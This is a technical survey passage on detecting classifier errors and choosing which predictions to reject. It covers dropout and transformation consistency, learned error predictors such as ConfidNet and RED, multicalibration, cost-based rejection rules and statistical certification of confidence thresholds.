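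Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time and averages the softmax outputs of many runs on the same input. This requires training only one network, but the network must include dropout, and the user must be able to control it at test time.

The runs share most of their weights, so their errors are less likely to cancel out than those of separately trained networks. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, noted that the method normally needed 30 or 50 runs per image. On their standard classifiers, its error AUROC was 0.803 on STL-10 and 0.834 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.806 and 0.834 for the MSP from a single run.

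### Agreement under flips and other transformations

A classifier can also make repeated predictions on altered copies of an image. A horizontal flip or a slight zoom doesn't normally change what an image shows, so a large change in the output suggests the prediction is unreliable. The method works with any image classifier and needs only its outputs.

Bahat and colleagues compared the softmax outputs for an image, *p*, with those for its mirror image, *q*, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

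D = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

If the outputs are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the mirror image, the divergence is 0.03. If the mirror image instead gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which changes the predicted label, the divergence is 0.37. A higher divergence means less confidence in the original prediction.

On standard classifiers, this score was only slightly better than the MSP, with error AUROCs of 0.814 against 0.806 on STL-10 and 0.835 against 0.834 on CIFAR-100. On versions fine-tuned with adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause errors, it was worse than the MSP on both datasets. The researchers got larger gains by training a small network on the logits from several transformed copies of each image. Whether the classifier had seen flipped images in training made no meaningful difference. A network can learn to label an image and its flipped copy correctly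 most of the time without learning to give them the same output.

In a much broader test in 2026, Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of changes that leave the label the same and one minus the mean change in the MSP. For example, if five of the six changes leave the label the same and the MSP moves by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.90)/2 = 0.867.

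On clean images, the consistency score ranked errors less accurately than the MSP in every model family tested. For CNNs with frozen features, its error AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Changing the weights of the score's two parts did not close the AUROC gap.

Kalita and Singh have an explanation based on the logit margin. For a label to change, another class has to overtake the predicted one, so the fall in the top logit plus the rise in the other must at least equal the margin. If *L* is the length of the vector of logit changes, those two changes can add up to at most √2 × L. A label can therefore change only if:

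logit margin ≤ √2 × L

If an image has logits (5, 2, 0), its margin is 3. A transformation that moves the logits by a Euclidean distance of 2 can't change the label, because it can shrink the margin by at most √2 × 2, or about 2.83. The labels that change are mostly those with small margins, which the original output already shows to be doubtful. Consistency can add information only if the logits of misclassified images move further than those of correctly classified images with the same margin. On clean data, the size of the movement at a fixed margin predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

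Consistency can do better than confidence scores when something has distorted those scores. It beat the margin on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, although the gain did not carry over to kinds of shift absent from training. When an attacker changed pixels by at most 2/255 of their range, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the MSP. This test doesn't show how well consistency ranks ordinary errors.

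A classifier can also give the same wrong answer for every transformed version of an input, so flipping or blurring the image won't reveal the error. On the retinal scans in OCTMNIST, many errors persisted under all the transformations, even after the researchers trained the whole network on this kind of image. A difference in class frequencies between the training and test data accounted for about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

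Test-time augmentation averages the outputs from the transformed copies, as an ensemble does with its members, instead of measuring their agreement. This assumes that the average output for the copies is close to the output for the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested the method on small images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, and found that the assumption fails systematically. Averaging can also change the predicted label, so a builder needs to measure accuracy again before using the method.

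### A comparison with implausible baselines

Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, proposed detecting errors from how activations, the numbers computed inside a network, change from layer to layer. The method records activations at five points in a ResNet-50, extracts frequency patterns and summary statistics, and feeds these to a small monitoring network trained to recognise errors. On CIFAR-10 it had an error AUROC of 79.0 ± 25.3%, compared with 50.5% for the MSP, 52.9% for energy and 50.2% for an ensemble of three networks. Arunan J describes this as an improvement of 25 to 30 percentage points over confidence scores.

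The MSP's low score should have been a warning, since Hendrycks and Gimpel, Granese and colleagues, and Jaeger and colleagues all measured error AUROCs of 93% to 94% for it on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues measured 90% on a classifier with 94.3% accuracy, close to the 94% accuracy reported for this ResNet-50. The new method averages 79%, which is worse than all of these baseline results.

The paper attributes the low baselines to correct and wrong predictions coming from the same data, which makes them harder to separate than familiar and unfamiliar images. But that was equally true in the earlier studies. Rounding of the MSP can't be the whole explanation either, because energy doesn't go through softmax and did almost as badly. Nothing else in the described setup explains the difference, so the cause remains unknown. The Mahalanobis distance scored 32.7%, so reversing its order would have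 given 67.3%, the best result of any baseline.

The 79.0% is also an average of three very different scores. The monitor scored 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2% with different random seeds. A conventional 95% confidence interval from these scores runs from about 16% to above 100%, so the true average could be no better than guessing. The paper's detailed comparisons used only the seed that scored 90.9%. In one of them, removing one of the frequency analyses raised the score to 95.8%.

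Even the two high scores are hard to interpret. The monitor was both trained and evaluated on errors from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and the paper does not describe splitting these images into separate training and test sets. If some images were used for both, the monitor could have scored well by memorising which ones the classifier got wrong.

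## Training a model to predict the errors

A second model can learn from a classifier's past errors which inputs it is likely to get wrong. The basic procedure needs labelled data that played no part in the classifier's training:

1. Run the classifier on these data and record its outputs.
2. Mark each prediction 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the mark from whatever will be observable in use, such as the input, the logits or the features.

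If the second model minimises squared error or log-loss, its ideal output for an input is the average mark among inputs with the same features. This average is the probability of error, r(s), from the first section.

Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021), in *Accountable Error Characterization*, applied the procedure to a classifier that labels text as negative, neutral or positive. They trained a CNN on film reviews and ran it on 11,664 tweets about airlines. It misclassified 4,655 of them. They then fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the errors from grammatical relations, emotion words, names, dates and signs of a question.

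On 1,862 other tweets, the forest did about as well at finding errors as the classifier's own confidence. Of the 40 tweets the forest ranked as most likely to be errors, 33 were errors, compared with 30 of the 40 on which the classifier was least confident. The counts were 38 and 37 in the top 50, and 7 and 8 in the top 10. Differences this small don't show which ranking is better. The forest was trained on airline tweets and the classifier only on film reviews, so a fairer comparison would use the same classifier retrained on the forest's training tweets.

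Misra and colleagues discarded correct predictions at random until half of the remaining examples were errors. Balancing the data this way keeps the second model from labeling every prediction correct, but it also inflates the predicted probabilities of error. Multiplying the odds of error by the original ratio of errors to correct predictions undoes the inflation without changing the ranking. For example, the forest gave an error probability of 0.84, or odds of 5.25, to a tweeted complaint that a plane smelled of onion rings. Multiplying by the original ratio of 0.66 gives odds of about 3.5, or a probability of 0.78. For a classifier with an error rate of 5%, the same 0.84 would become 0.22.

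### Predicting errors before the classifier runs

The random forest needs only the text, so it could run before the sentiment classifier. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the term "assessor" for a model that predicts from the input alone whether another system will succeed. An assessor can hold back inputs that the system would probably get wrong, or send each input to whichever of several systems is most likely to handle it correctly. Holding inputs back saves computation only if the share held back is larger than the ratio of the assessor's computation per input to the classifier's. For example, an assessor that uses a tenth as much computation as the classifier has to hold back more than a tenth of the inputs.

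Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a powerful enough second model could compute the classifier's internal numbers from the input alone. A small assessor can't, so without the classifier's output it has to use the right-or-wrong marks to learn what the MSP would have provided directly. If the classifier is going to run anyway, its outputs should be among the second model's inputs.

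### Why the classifier's own training data serve badly

The largest labelled dataset available is usually the classifier's training set, but the classifier makes few errors on it. A network with 99.5% accuracy on 50,000 training images gets 250 of them wrong. If its accuracy on new images is 94%, it would get 3,000 of 50,000 new images wrong.

The 250 errors may also differ from the errors the classifier makes in use. A network can memorise a hard training image and label it correctly with a high MSP, even though it would fail on a similar new image. The second model then learns to predict that the classifier will label such images correctly. The errors that remain after memorisation may be mostly on mislabelled or very unusual images.

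Held-out images give realistic errors, but there may not be many. Setting aside 5,000 images at 94% accuracy yields about 300 errors and leaves fewer images for training the classifier. An alternative is to split the training data into five parts and train five networks, each on four of the parts. Each network then labels the part it has not seen, which would give roughly 3,000 realistic errors. These errors come from five different networks, but networks with similar training share many of their errors, as shown in the first section. The method suits second models that use the input or the softmax outputs. It is less suitable for those that use features, because a feature with the same index can represent different things in different networks.

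A second model that has few errors to learn from can be worse than no second model. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) tested RelU, a score that learns to estimate uncertainty from labelled examples. They trained it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which the classifier would have got only about 25 wrong. RelU had an error AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the MSP. It also did worse on ImageNet, scoring 0.80 against 0.86, even though it had about 1,200 errors to learn from. Yan and Weng were promoting a rival method, so others might get better results from RelU.

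### ConfidNet

ConfidNet replaces the right-or-wrong marks with a graded target. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the true-class probability, which is the classifier's softmax output for the correct label. If the outputs are 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "fox" and 0.09 for "dog", the target is 0.67 when the image shows a cat and 0.24 when it shows a fox. With *K* classes, the prediction is always correct if the target is above 1/2 and always wrong if it is below 1/*K*, but it can be either if the target is in between.

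ConfidNet takes the features from just before the classifier's last layer, passes them through five more layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between this number and the target, while the classifier stays fixed. In a second stage, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the classifier's earlier layers for the same task, which raised average precision by one or two percentage points. The original classifier still makes the predictions, so its errors don't change.

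| Dataset | Error AUROC, MSP | Error AUROC, ConfidNet | Average precision, MSP | Average precision, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| CamVid (pixels in road scenes) | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.505 |

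The MNIST row is for a simple network with one hidden layer. Elsewhere, ConfidNet's error AUROC was higher by less than a percentage point.

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training data, which usually worked better than training it on a held-out tenth. With held-out data, average precision on MNIST fell from 0.573 to 0.334, below the MSP's 0.377. It also fell below the MSP on SVHN. The researchers attribute this to the small number of errors in the held-out sets. Held-out data helped only on CIFAR-100, by 0.2 percentage points. The classifier there had 95.6% accuracy on its training data and 66.0% on the held-out images, or about 2,000 and 1,700 errors. With similar numbers of errors in the two sets, it made little difference whether the errors came from training or held-out images.

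The graded target may explain why training data worked, since it gives ConfidNet something to learn from every image, including the many that the classifier gets right. When the researchers used right-or-wrong labels instead, average precision on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.499 to 0.480.

In principle, however, the graded target is the wrong one. A model that minimises squared error learns the average target, which for a given input is:

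Σ (true probability of class k) × pₖ

If the softmax outputs are exact, this equals Σ pₖ², the DOCTOR score. That score can rank one prediction above another even when both are equally likely to be wrong. Training on labels that mark each prediction as right or wrong leads to the correct ranking if there are enough labels.

A larger ConfidNet doesn't seem to help. In the follow-up paper *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), adding more layers left its performance unchanged.

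### RED

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) keeps the MSP and trains a second model to correct it. The method, RED, calculates a residual for each labelled example, which is 1 minus the MSP if the prediction is right and 0 minus the MSP if it is wrong. At an MSP of 0.90, a correct prediction has a residual of +0.10 and an error has one of −0.90. A Gaussian process then predicts the residual for a new input from those of similar examples, where similarity depends on both the input and its softmax outputs. The final score is the MSP plus the predicted residual.

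Suppose ten examples are nearly identical to the new input. All have an MSP of 0.90, and the classifier is right on seven of them, so their average residual is −0.20. The Gaussian process applies n/(n + λ) of this correction, where *n* is the number of similar examples and λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the true correction. If λ is 2, it applies 10/12 of the correction and the score becomes 0.73. With one similar example it would apply a third, and with none it would leave the MSP unchanged. The process also outputs a variance, which is larger for inputs unlike the training examples.

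Qiu and Miikkulainen compared eight methods on 125 datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of mostly small, tabular datasets. The table gives the average rank by error AUROC for six of the methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| RED | 1.65 |
| MSP | 2.80 |
| Entropy | 3.26 |
| Trust Score | 3.76 |
| Introspection-Net | 5.71 |
| ConfidNet | 5.97 |

RED was significantly better than the MSP on 61 datasets and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on 60. The tests used ten random splits of each dataset, which share many examples, so too many differences probably came out as significant.

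Introspection-Net uses the logits to predict whether the classifier is right. It and ConfidNet both learn a confidence score from scratch, and both ranked well below the MSP. A Gaussian process on its own did no better, with an average rank of 6.24. RED's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from starting with the MSP and changing it only where there is evidence for a change.

RED's gains on images were modest. Average precision rose from 0.471 with the MSP to 0.499 with RED on CIFAR-10, and from 0.718 to 0.734 on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet scored 0.458 and 0.721, so it was worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100. But every method in this test received only the logits, so ConfidNet lacked the features it was designed to use. Trust Score did better than the MSP here, though it had done worse in the tests by Corbière and colleagues. How well these methods generalise appears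 to depend on their inputs, so results from one set of inputs don't carry over to another.

RED learns from the classifier's training and validation data together. If the classifier makes no mistakes on either, RED has no errors to learn from, so the builder has to set aside other data that the classifier sometimes gets wrong.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model turns images and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it can compare. A user can make it a classifier by giving it a list of class names. The model then measures how similar an image is to each name, and a softmax converts these similarities into class probabilities. The user can change the classes by editing the list, without retraining the model.

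The list of possible labels affects how likely an error is. A photograph of a Norfolk terrier is easy to label if the alternatives are "car" and "boat", but hard if "Norwich terrier" is among them. The classifier can predict the same label in both cases, so a model trained to predict errors from only the image and the predicted label can't tell the two cases apart.

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to predict whether a vision-language model's classification is right or wrong. The second model takes the image embedding, the embedding of the predicted class name, and an image-dependent summary of all the class names. Its weighted loss can keep the more numerous correct predictions from dominating training. Because it needs only the embeddings, it also works without access to the vision-language model itself. Lafon and colleagues report significant gains over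 earlier methods on a range of datasets.

A user with enough labelled images to train such an error predictor could also use them to adapt the classifier. Both options are worth testing, because an error predictor that predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does may mean the classifier can be improved.

### Loss prediction and multicalibration

A classifier is multicalibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies within many subgroups of inputs, not just overall. In the earlier example of grouping loss, half of the predictions made at 0.90 are right 99% of the time and the other half 81%, so the classifier is calibrated at 0.90 but not multicalibrated. A second model that can recognise the two halves would estimate error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.19, raising the error AUROC among these predictions from 0.5 to 0.75.

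The second model's estimates can also be used to correct the classifier's confidence, changing it from 0.90 to 0.99 in one half and to 0.81 in the other. After that correction, the second model predicts errors no better than the classifier's own confidence does.

A classifier's loss measures how bad a prediction was, and its stated probability implies an estimate of that loss. For two-class problems, Gollakota and colleagues proved that a second model can beat this estimate if and only if the classifier is not multicalibrated, meaning that its probabilities are miscalibrated in some relevant subgroup of inputs. Which subgroups are relevant depends on what the second model receives. A model that receives only the classifier's output can find ordinary miscalibration, while one that receives the input or the features can find miscalibration in subgroups defined by them.

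Some failures can't be detected with a particular loss. The squared difference between a stated probability of 0.5 and a label of 0 or 1 is always 0.25, so a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input predicts its own squared loss perfectly, even if one of the classes never occurs. Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking with several losses that miss different failures.

A second model can also use information that the classifier never received. In one example, a hospital uses an X-ray classifier trained on images from many other hospitals. The hospital also has its patients' medical histories and a doctor's observations. Even a classifier that has extracted everything useful from the X-rays can fail to be multicalibrated once the histories are taken into account.

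Rabanser and Papernot used loss prediction to look for unused information in ResNet-18 classifiers. They trained each classifier on 80% of the training data, then used the other 20% to train a small second network to estimate the probability of error from the classifier's 512 features. They compared this estimate with the classifier's own, one minus the MSP, and defined the second network's advantage as the classifier's mean squared error minus the second network's. On CIFAR-10, the advantage barely changed as the classifier trained. For standard classifiers, it grew considerably on CIFAR-100, even after temperature scaling, and grew even more on Stanford Cars. For deep ensembles, it stayed flat on all three datasets.

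Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a flat line means the classifier's confidence already contains nearly all the ranking information. But they plotted the change since the first round of training, so the line would also be flat if a second model had a large but constant advantage over the classifier's confidence. Squared error has another drawback here, because a second model can reduce it by correcting overconfidence without changing the order of any predictions. A builder should therefore also measure the error AUROC.

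They also derive a limit on ranking error from the second model's advantage, but their proof leaves out a division by the coverage. A version that does hold, with the advantage measured for the best possible second model, is:

ranking error at coverage c ≤ √(2 × advantage / c)

The missing *c* matters to anyone who plans to accept few predictions. Suppose a two-class classifier is always right on a recognisable 1% of inputs and right half the time on the rest, but gives every prediction a confidence of 0.505. The best second model has an advantage of only about 0.0025, so by the published limit the ranking error would be at most 0.07. But accepting only the 1% of predictions that the second model ranks highest raises accuracy from 50.5% to 100%.

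Even when a second model has no advantage, the classifier may be far from a perfect ordering, because part of the gap comes from outcomes that the input does not determine, and no second model can close that part.

### Training the classifier to rank its errors lower

A developer can train the classifier so that its own confidence is more reliably lower on errors than on correct predictions, instead of adding a second model. Changing the training also changes which errors the classifier makes, so any comparison has to include accuracy.

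Self-adaptive training gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions. In Rabanser and Papernot's version, the first half of training is normal. After that, each new target is 90% of the old target plus 10% of the current prediction. If the label is "cat" but the network keeps giving "cat" a probability of 0.2, the target for "cat" falls from 1 to about 0.48 in ten rounds. An extra "abstain" class takes up the remaining probability. Training therefore stops pushing the network to memorise examples that don't fit, some of which have wrong labels.

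OpenMix (2023) blends training images with images from outside the task to create uncertain examples, and trains the network to reject them. The drawback is that it needs extra data. For CIFAR-10, OpenMix used 300,000 additional images, six times as many as the training set.

Radius-aware training (RAT), which Yan and Weng introduced in 2025, needs no extra data. It is based on what they call the robust radius, the distance from an image to the classifier's decision boundary. This is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label, measured by the largest change to any pixel. On a standard ResNet-18, the median radius was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for errors.

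Computing the exact distance is impractical for a large network. Yan and Weng estimate it by changing every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction makes the predicted label less likely. One version searches for the amount at which the label changes. A faster one measures how quickly each other class gains on the predicted class and extrapolates:

distance to class k = (z₁ − zₖ) / (rate at which zₖ gains on z₁)

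The smallest distance is the score. The printed formula reverses the sign of the denominator, which would exclude exactly the classes that are gaining. Suppose the logits are (5, 2, 0). If the second class gains 3,000 on the first per unit of pixel change and the third gains 10,000, the distances are 0.001 and 0.0005. The label would change to the third class first, although the second has the smaller margin.

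Ordinary adversarial training trains a network on images altered to increase its loss, which moves both correct predictions and errors away from the decision boundary. RAT does this only for images the network currently gets right, and alters the images it gets wrong to reduce the loss instead. This is meant to push correct predictions away from the boundary and keep errors close to it. Each pixel changes by at most 0.001, and the network also trains on the unaltered images.

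The table shows error AUROCs on clean images, with AUGRC in brackets. The AUGRC values are derived from the published accuracies and error AUROCs.

| Dataset and network | Standard training, MSP | OpenMix | RAT, MSP | RAT, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.898 (0.0027) | 0.955 (0.0017) | 0.937 (0.0018) | 0.959 (0.0013) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 (0.0033) | 0.921 (0.0045) | 0.941 (0.0034) | 0.948 (0.0031) |
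| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.867 (0.0347) | 0.902 (0.0276) | 0.894 (0.0316) | 0.893 (0.0317) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 (0.0543) | 0.866 (0.0554) | 0.869 (0.0514) | 0.864 (0.0525) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 (0.0529) | 0.867 (0.0500) | 0.868 (0.0490) | 0.847 (0.0527) |

RAT with the MSP had a higher error AUROC than standard training in all five tests. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, it lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 95.7%, and its AUGRC was slightly worse than standard training's. On the same network, OpenMix lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and its AUGRC was much worse.

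The distance score was best on CIFAR-10 but not elsewhere. On ImageNet, it ranked the RAT classifier's errors less well than the classifier's own MSP did. Anyone who trains with RAT should compare both scores on validation data.

On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, much of the improvement did not depend on RAT. Using distance instead of the MSP raised the error AUROC of a standard network from 0.898 to 0.926. Some of that gain could come from rounding in the MSP, and computing the log-odds from the logits would settle this. With the distance score, ordinary adversarial training reached 0.955 and RAT 0.959, a difference smaller than the reported variation between runs. The opposite of adversarial training, which alters every image to reduce the loss, reached 0.950. The separation that RAT is meant to create therefore may not explain the better ranking. The RAT networks were also trained with mixup,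 which complicates comparisons with the standard ones.

The fast distance estimate processed 825 images per second on two graphics cards, compared with 952 for the MSP and 60 for the version that searches for the boundary. Its error AUROC was only 0.001 below that of the slower version.

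## Choosing which inputs to reject

The system accepts predictions whose confidence scores are above a set threshold and rejects the rest. A rejected input goes to a person, a slower classifier or some other source of information. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that checks its GPS data or alerts the driver when it has low confidence in its reading of a road sign. The builder can set the threshold based on the consequences of errors and rejections, a target coverage, or a limit on the error rate among accepted predictions.

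### Chow's rule

Suppose that accepting a wrong prediction costs C_error, rejecting any prediction costs C_reject, and accepting a correct prediction costs nothing. For an input with probability of error r(s), accepting has an expected cost of r(s) × C_error, while rejecting always costs C_reject. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when:

r(s) > C_reject / C_error

Chow's rule is to either classify or reject each input, whichever has the lower expected loss. This minimizes the total expected loss, because the total is the sum of the expected losses for each input.

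Suppose a clinic loses 500 euros on each wrong answer it accepts and pays 20 euros for a radiologist to review a scan. The ratio is 20/500, so the clinic should reject any prediction with a probability of error above 0.04. Classifier A from the first section has a probability of error of 0.40 on 200 of 1,000 images and 0.025 on the other 800. If the radiologist is always right, the expected costs in euros are:

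| Policy | Reviews | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Reject the 200 riskier predictions | 4,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Reject everything | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

If reviews cost 10 euros, the ratio would be 0.02 and rejecting everything would be cheapest. If the radiologist also gets 2% of scans wrong, a 20-euro review costs 20 + 0.02 × 500 = 30 euros on average, and the threshold rises to 0.06. The cost can also vary by input, for instance when reviews cost more at night, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this.

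Some errors also cost more than others. Suppose a missed tumour costs 1,000 euros, a false alarm 50 and a review 20, and let *p* be the probability of a tumour. Accepting a "healthy" prediction costs 1,000*p* euros on average, and accepting a "tumour" prediction costs 50(1 − *p*). The clinic should accept "healthy" when *p* is below 0.02, accept "tumour" when it is above 0.60, and review everything in between. A "healthy" prediction with an MSP of 0.95 therefore needs a review, while a "tumour" prediction with an MSP of 0.70 does not. If the costs are unknown, the clinic can limit the rejection rate of each class separately, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes.

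Chow's rule needs the actual probability of error. If a classifier is right on only 90% of the predictions to which it assigns a probability of 0.97, the clinic in the first example would accept them at an expected cost of 50 euros each instead of paying 20 for a review. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities were far off. But errors in the estimates matter only if they put an input on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cost ratio of 0.2, a prediction is worth accepting whether its probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96.

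### Fixing the coverage or the accepted error rate

It is often hard to put a number on the harm done by an error or a rejection. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. A builder can instead fix the coverage, which is the share of inputs accepted, and minimise the error rate on those inputs, or limit that error rate and maximise the coverage.

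Fixing the coverage doesn't require labels. If a clinic's radiologists can review a fifth of its scans, the threshold is the score that a fifth of recent scans fall below. A limit on the error rate among accepted scans suits a clinic that must meet a quality standard, but finding the threshold requires labelled scans.

Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule is best whether the builder sets penalties for errors and rejections, a fixed coverage or an error limit. The rule accepts every input whose probability of error is below some threshold and rejects every input above it. At the threshold, it may have to accept a random share of inputs. This holds for any fixed classifier, even a poor one. The builder needs only a score that ranks inputs in the same order as their probabilities of error. With such a score, even a builder who starts from penalties can find the right threshold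 by choosing the one with the lowest total penalty on labelled data.

The three goals can still lead to different thresholds. If the error rate among classifier A's accepted predictions must be at most 5%, the user can accept all 800 safer predictions, which contain 20 errors, and about 57 of the 200 riskier ones, which add about 23 errors. The total is 43 errors in 857 predictions, or about 5%. With Chow's rule and a cost ratio of 0.05, the user would reject all 200 riskier predictions. The 5% limit applies to the average, so the user can accept some predictions that have a 40% chance of being wrong because the safer ones lower the average.

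### Certifying a threshold

The error rate on accepted inputs is uncertain when it is measured on a few hundred images. To certify that the true rate is below a limit, we need an upper bound that is rarely lower than the true rate.

The Clopper-Pearson bound provides one from the binomial distribution. Suppose the threshold accepts *m* labelled images, *k* of them wrong. The bound is the error rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

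Σ C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* images from *m*. If the true error rate were higher than *b*, a sample would have this few errors with probability less than δ. So with δ = 0.05, the true error rate is at or below the bound in at least 95% of samples.

With zero errors, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − b)^m = δ. Certifying a 5% limit at 95% confidence therefore requires 0.95^m to be at most 0.05:

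m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The builder needs 59 accepted images with no errors. A single error raises the requirement to 93, and two errors raise it to 124. A 1% limit requires 299 images even with no errors.

This calculation is for one threshold chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted to search for the threshold with the highest coverage, so they used a binary search:

1. Sort the labelled images by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
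2. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound for the accepted images.
3. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one threshold, and report its bound.

With 5,000 images, the search takes 13 steps, so each bound uses δ/13 instead of δ. The user still has to compare the final bound with the limit, because the last threshold tried can fail.

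Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this with the MSP at 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% error limit, a network with 93.5% accuracy accepted 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those predictions were wrong. On ImageNet, with a 5% limit, a ResNet-50 accepted 48.8% of the images, and 4.7% of those predictions were wrong. Researchers still use the method, for example to identify molecules from mass spectra in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026).

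The published proof sketch has a gap because it treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, but after the first step, the search chooses each threshold based on errors it has already counted in the same images. The simplest remedy is to fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels, and then correct for the number of thresholds on the list. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explicitly states the condition that the list be fixed first.

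### Correcting for many thresholds

If someone tests 315 rules and each has a 5% chance of passing when it should fail, at least one is likely to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% equally among the rules, so each gets 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. The chance that any of the bounds is too low is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% even when the rules are tested on some of the same images.

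With zero errors, the requirement becomes 0.95^m ≤ 0.05/315:

m ≥ ln(0.05/315) / ln(0.95) = 170.6

The builder now needs 171 accepted images with no errors. The table shows how many are needed for a 5% limit at 95% confidence with different numbers of rules.

| Rules tested | Accepted images needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 93 |
| 21 | 118 | 162 |
| 315 | 171 | 220 |

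The number of labelled images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules tested, but a few hundred may still not be enough. A builder can avoid the correction for testing many rules by choosing one threshold on one set of labelled images and certifying it on another.

Fixed-sequence testing also avoids it. The builder orders the thresholds before seeing the labels, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each at the full 5% level until one fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. The first threshold must accept enough images, because one that accepts only 40 can't pass a 5% error limit even with no errors, and the procedure would stop there.

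In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) therefore starts the sequence at a threshold expected to accept enough examples. He tested this on scores that predict whether a language model has solved a maths problem, with 67 to 158 labelled problems per model. When the limit was three quarters of the model's overall error rate, mean coverage rose from 5% with the Bonferroni correction to 16%, and the share of calibration samples that produced a certificate rose from 10% to 28%.

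### Certified coverage in *ShiftGuard*

*ShiftGuard* shows how the choice of score affects certification. The study trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one random seed, and the model misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images (92.92% accuracy). The study compared five scores: the MSP, entropy, the distance to the predicted class's average features, a combination of the first two, and a combination of all three. The combinations used logistic regression, fitted to 1,000 separate images, to estimate the probability of error.

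The study used 21 candidate thresholds for each score and calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images, which gives the 315 rules used above. The table shows the test results. The last four columns are for the 5% limit at 95% confidence.

| Score | Error AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most confident | Coverage, 250 images | Coverage, 500 images | Coverage, 1,000 images | Accepted error rate, 1,000 images |
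|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% | 2.05% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% | 2.05% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | not certified | not certified | 61.96% | 1.65% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | not certified | 67.67% | 80.61% | 2.21% |

Adding distance to the combination of the MSP and entropy lowered error AUROC by between 0.035 and 0.049, according to a paired bootstrap. The differences among the three confidence-based scores were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the loss in AUROC was among the confident predictions. At 90% coverage, the three-signal score accepted 286 errors, compared with 281 for entropy.

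The way the study combined the signals may be part of the problem. Most MSPs were close to 1, and the researcher suggests, without having tested it, that a little noise in the distance could therefore reorder many confident predictions. CANARY, which combines percentiles instead, gained slightly from distance. *ShiftGuard* also used a simpler distance and fitted its weights by maximizing the likelihood of the error labels, from only 76 errors.

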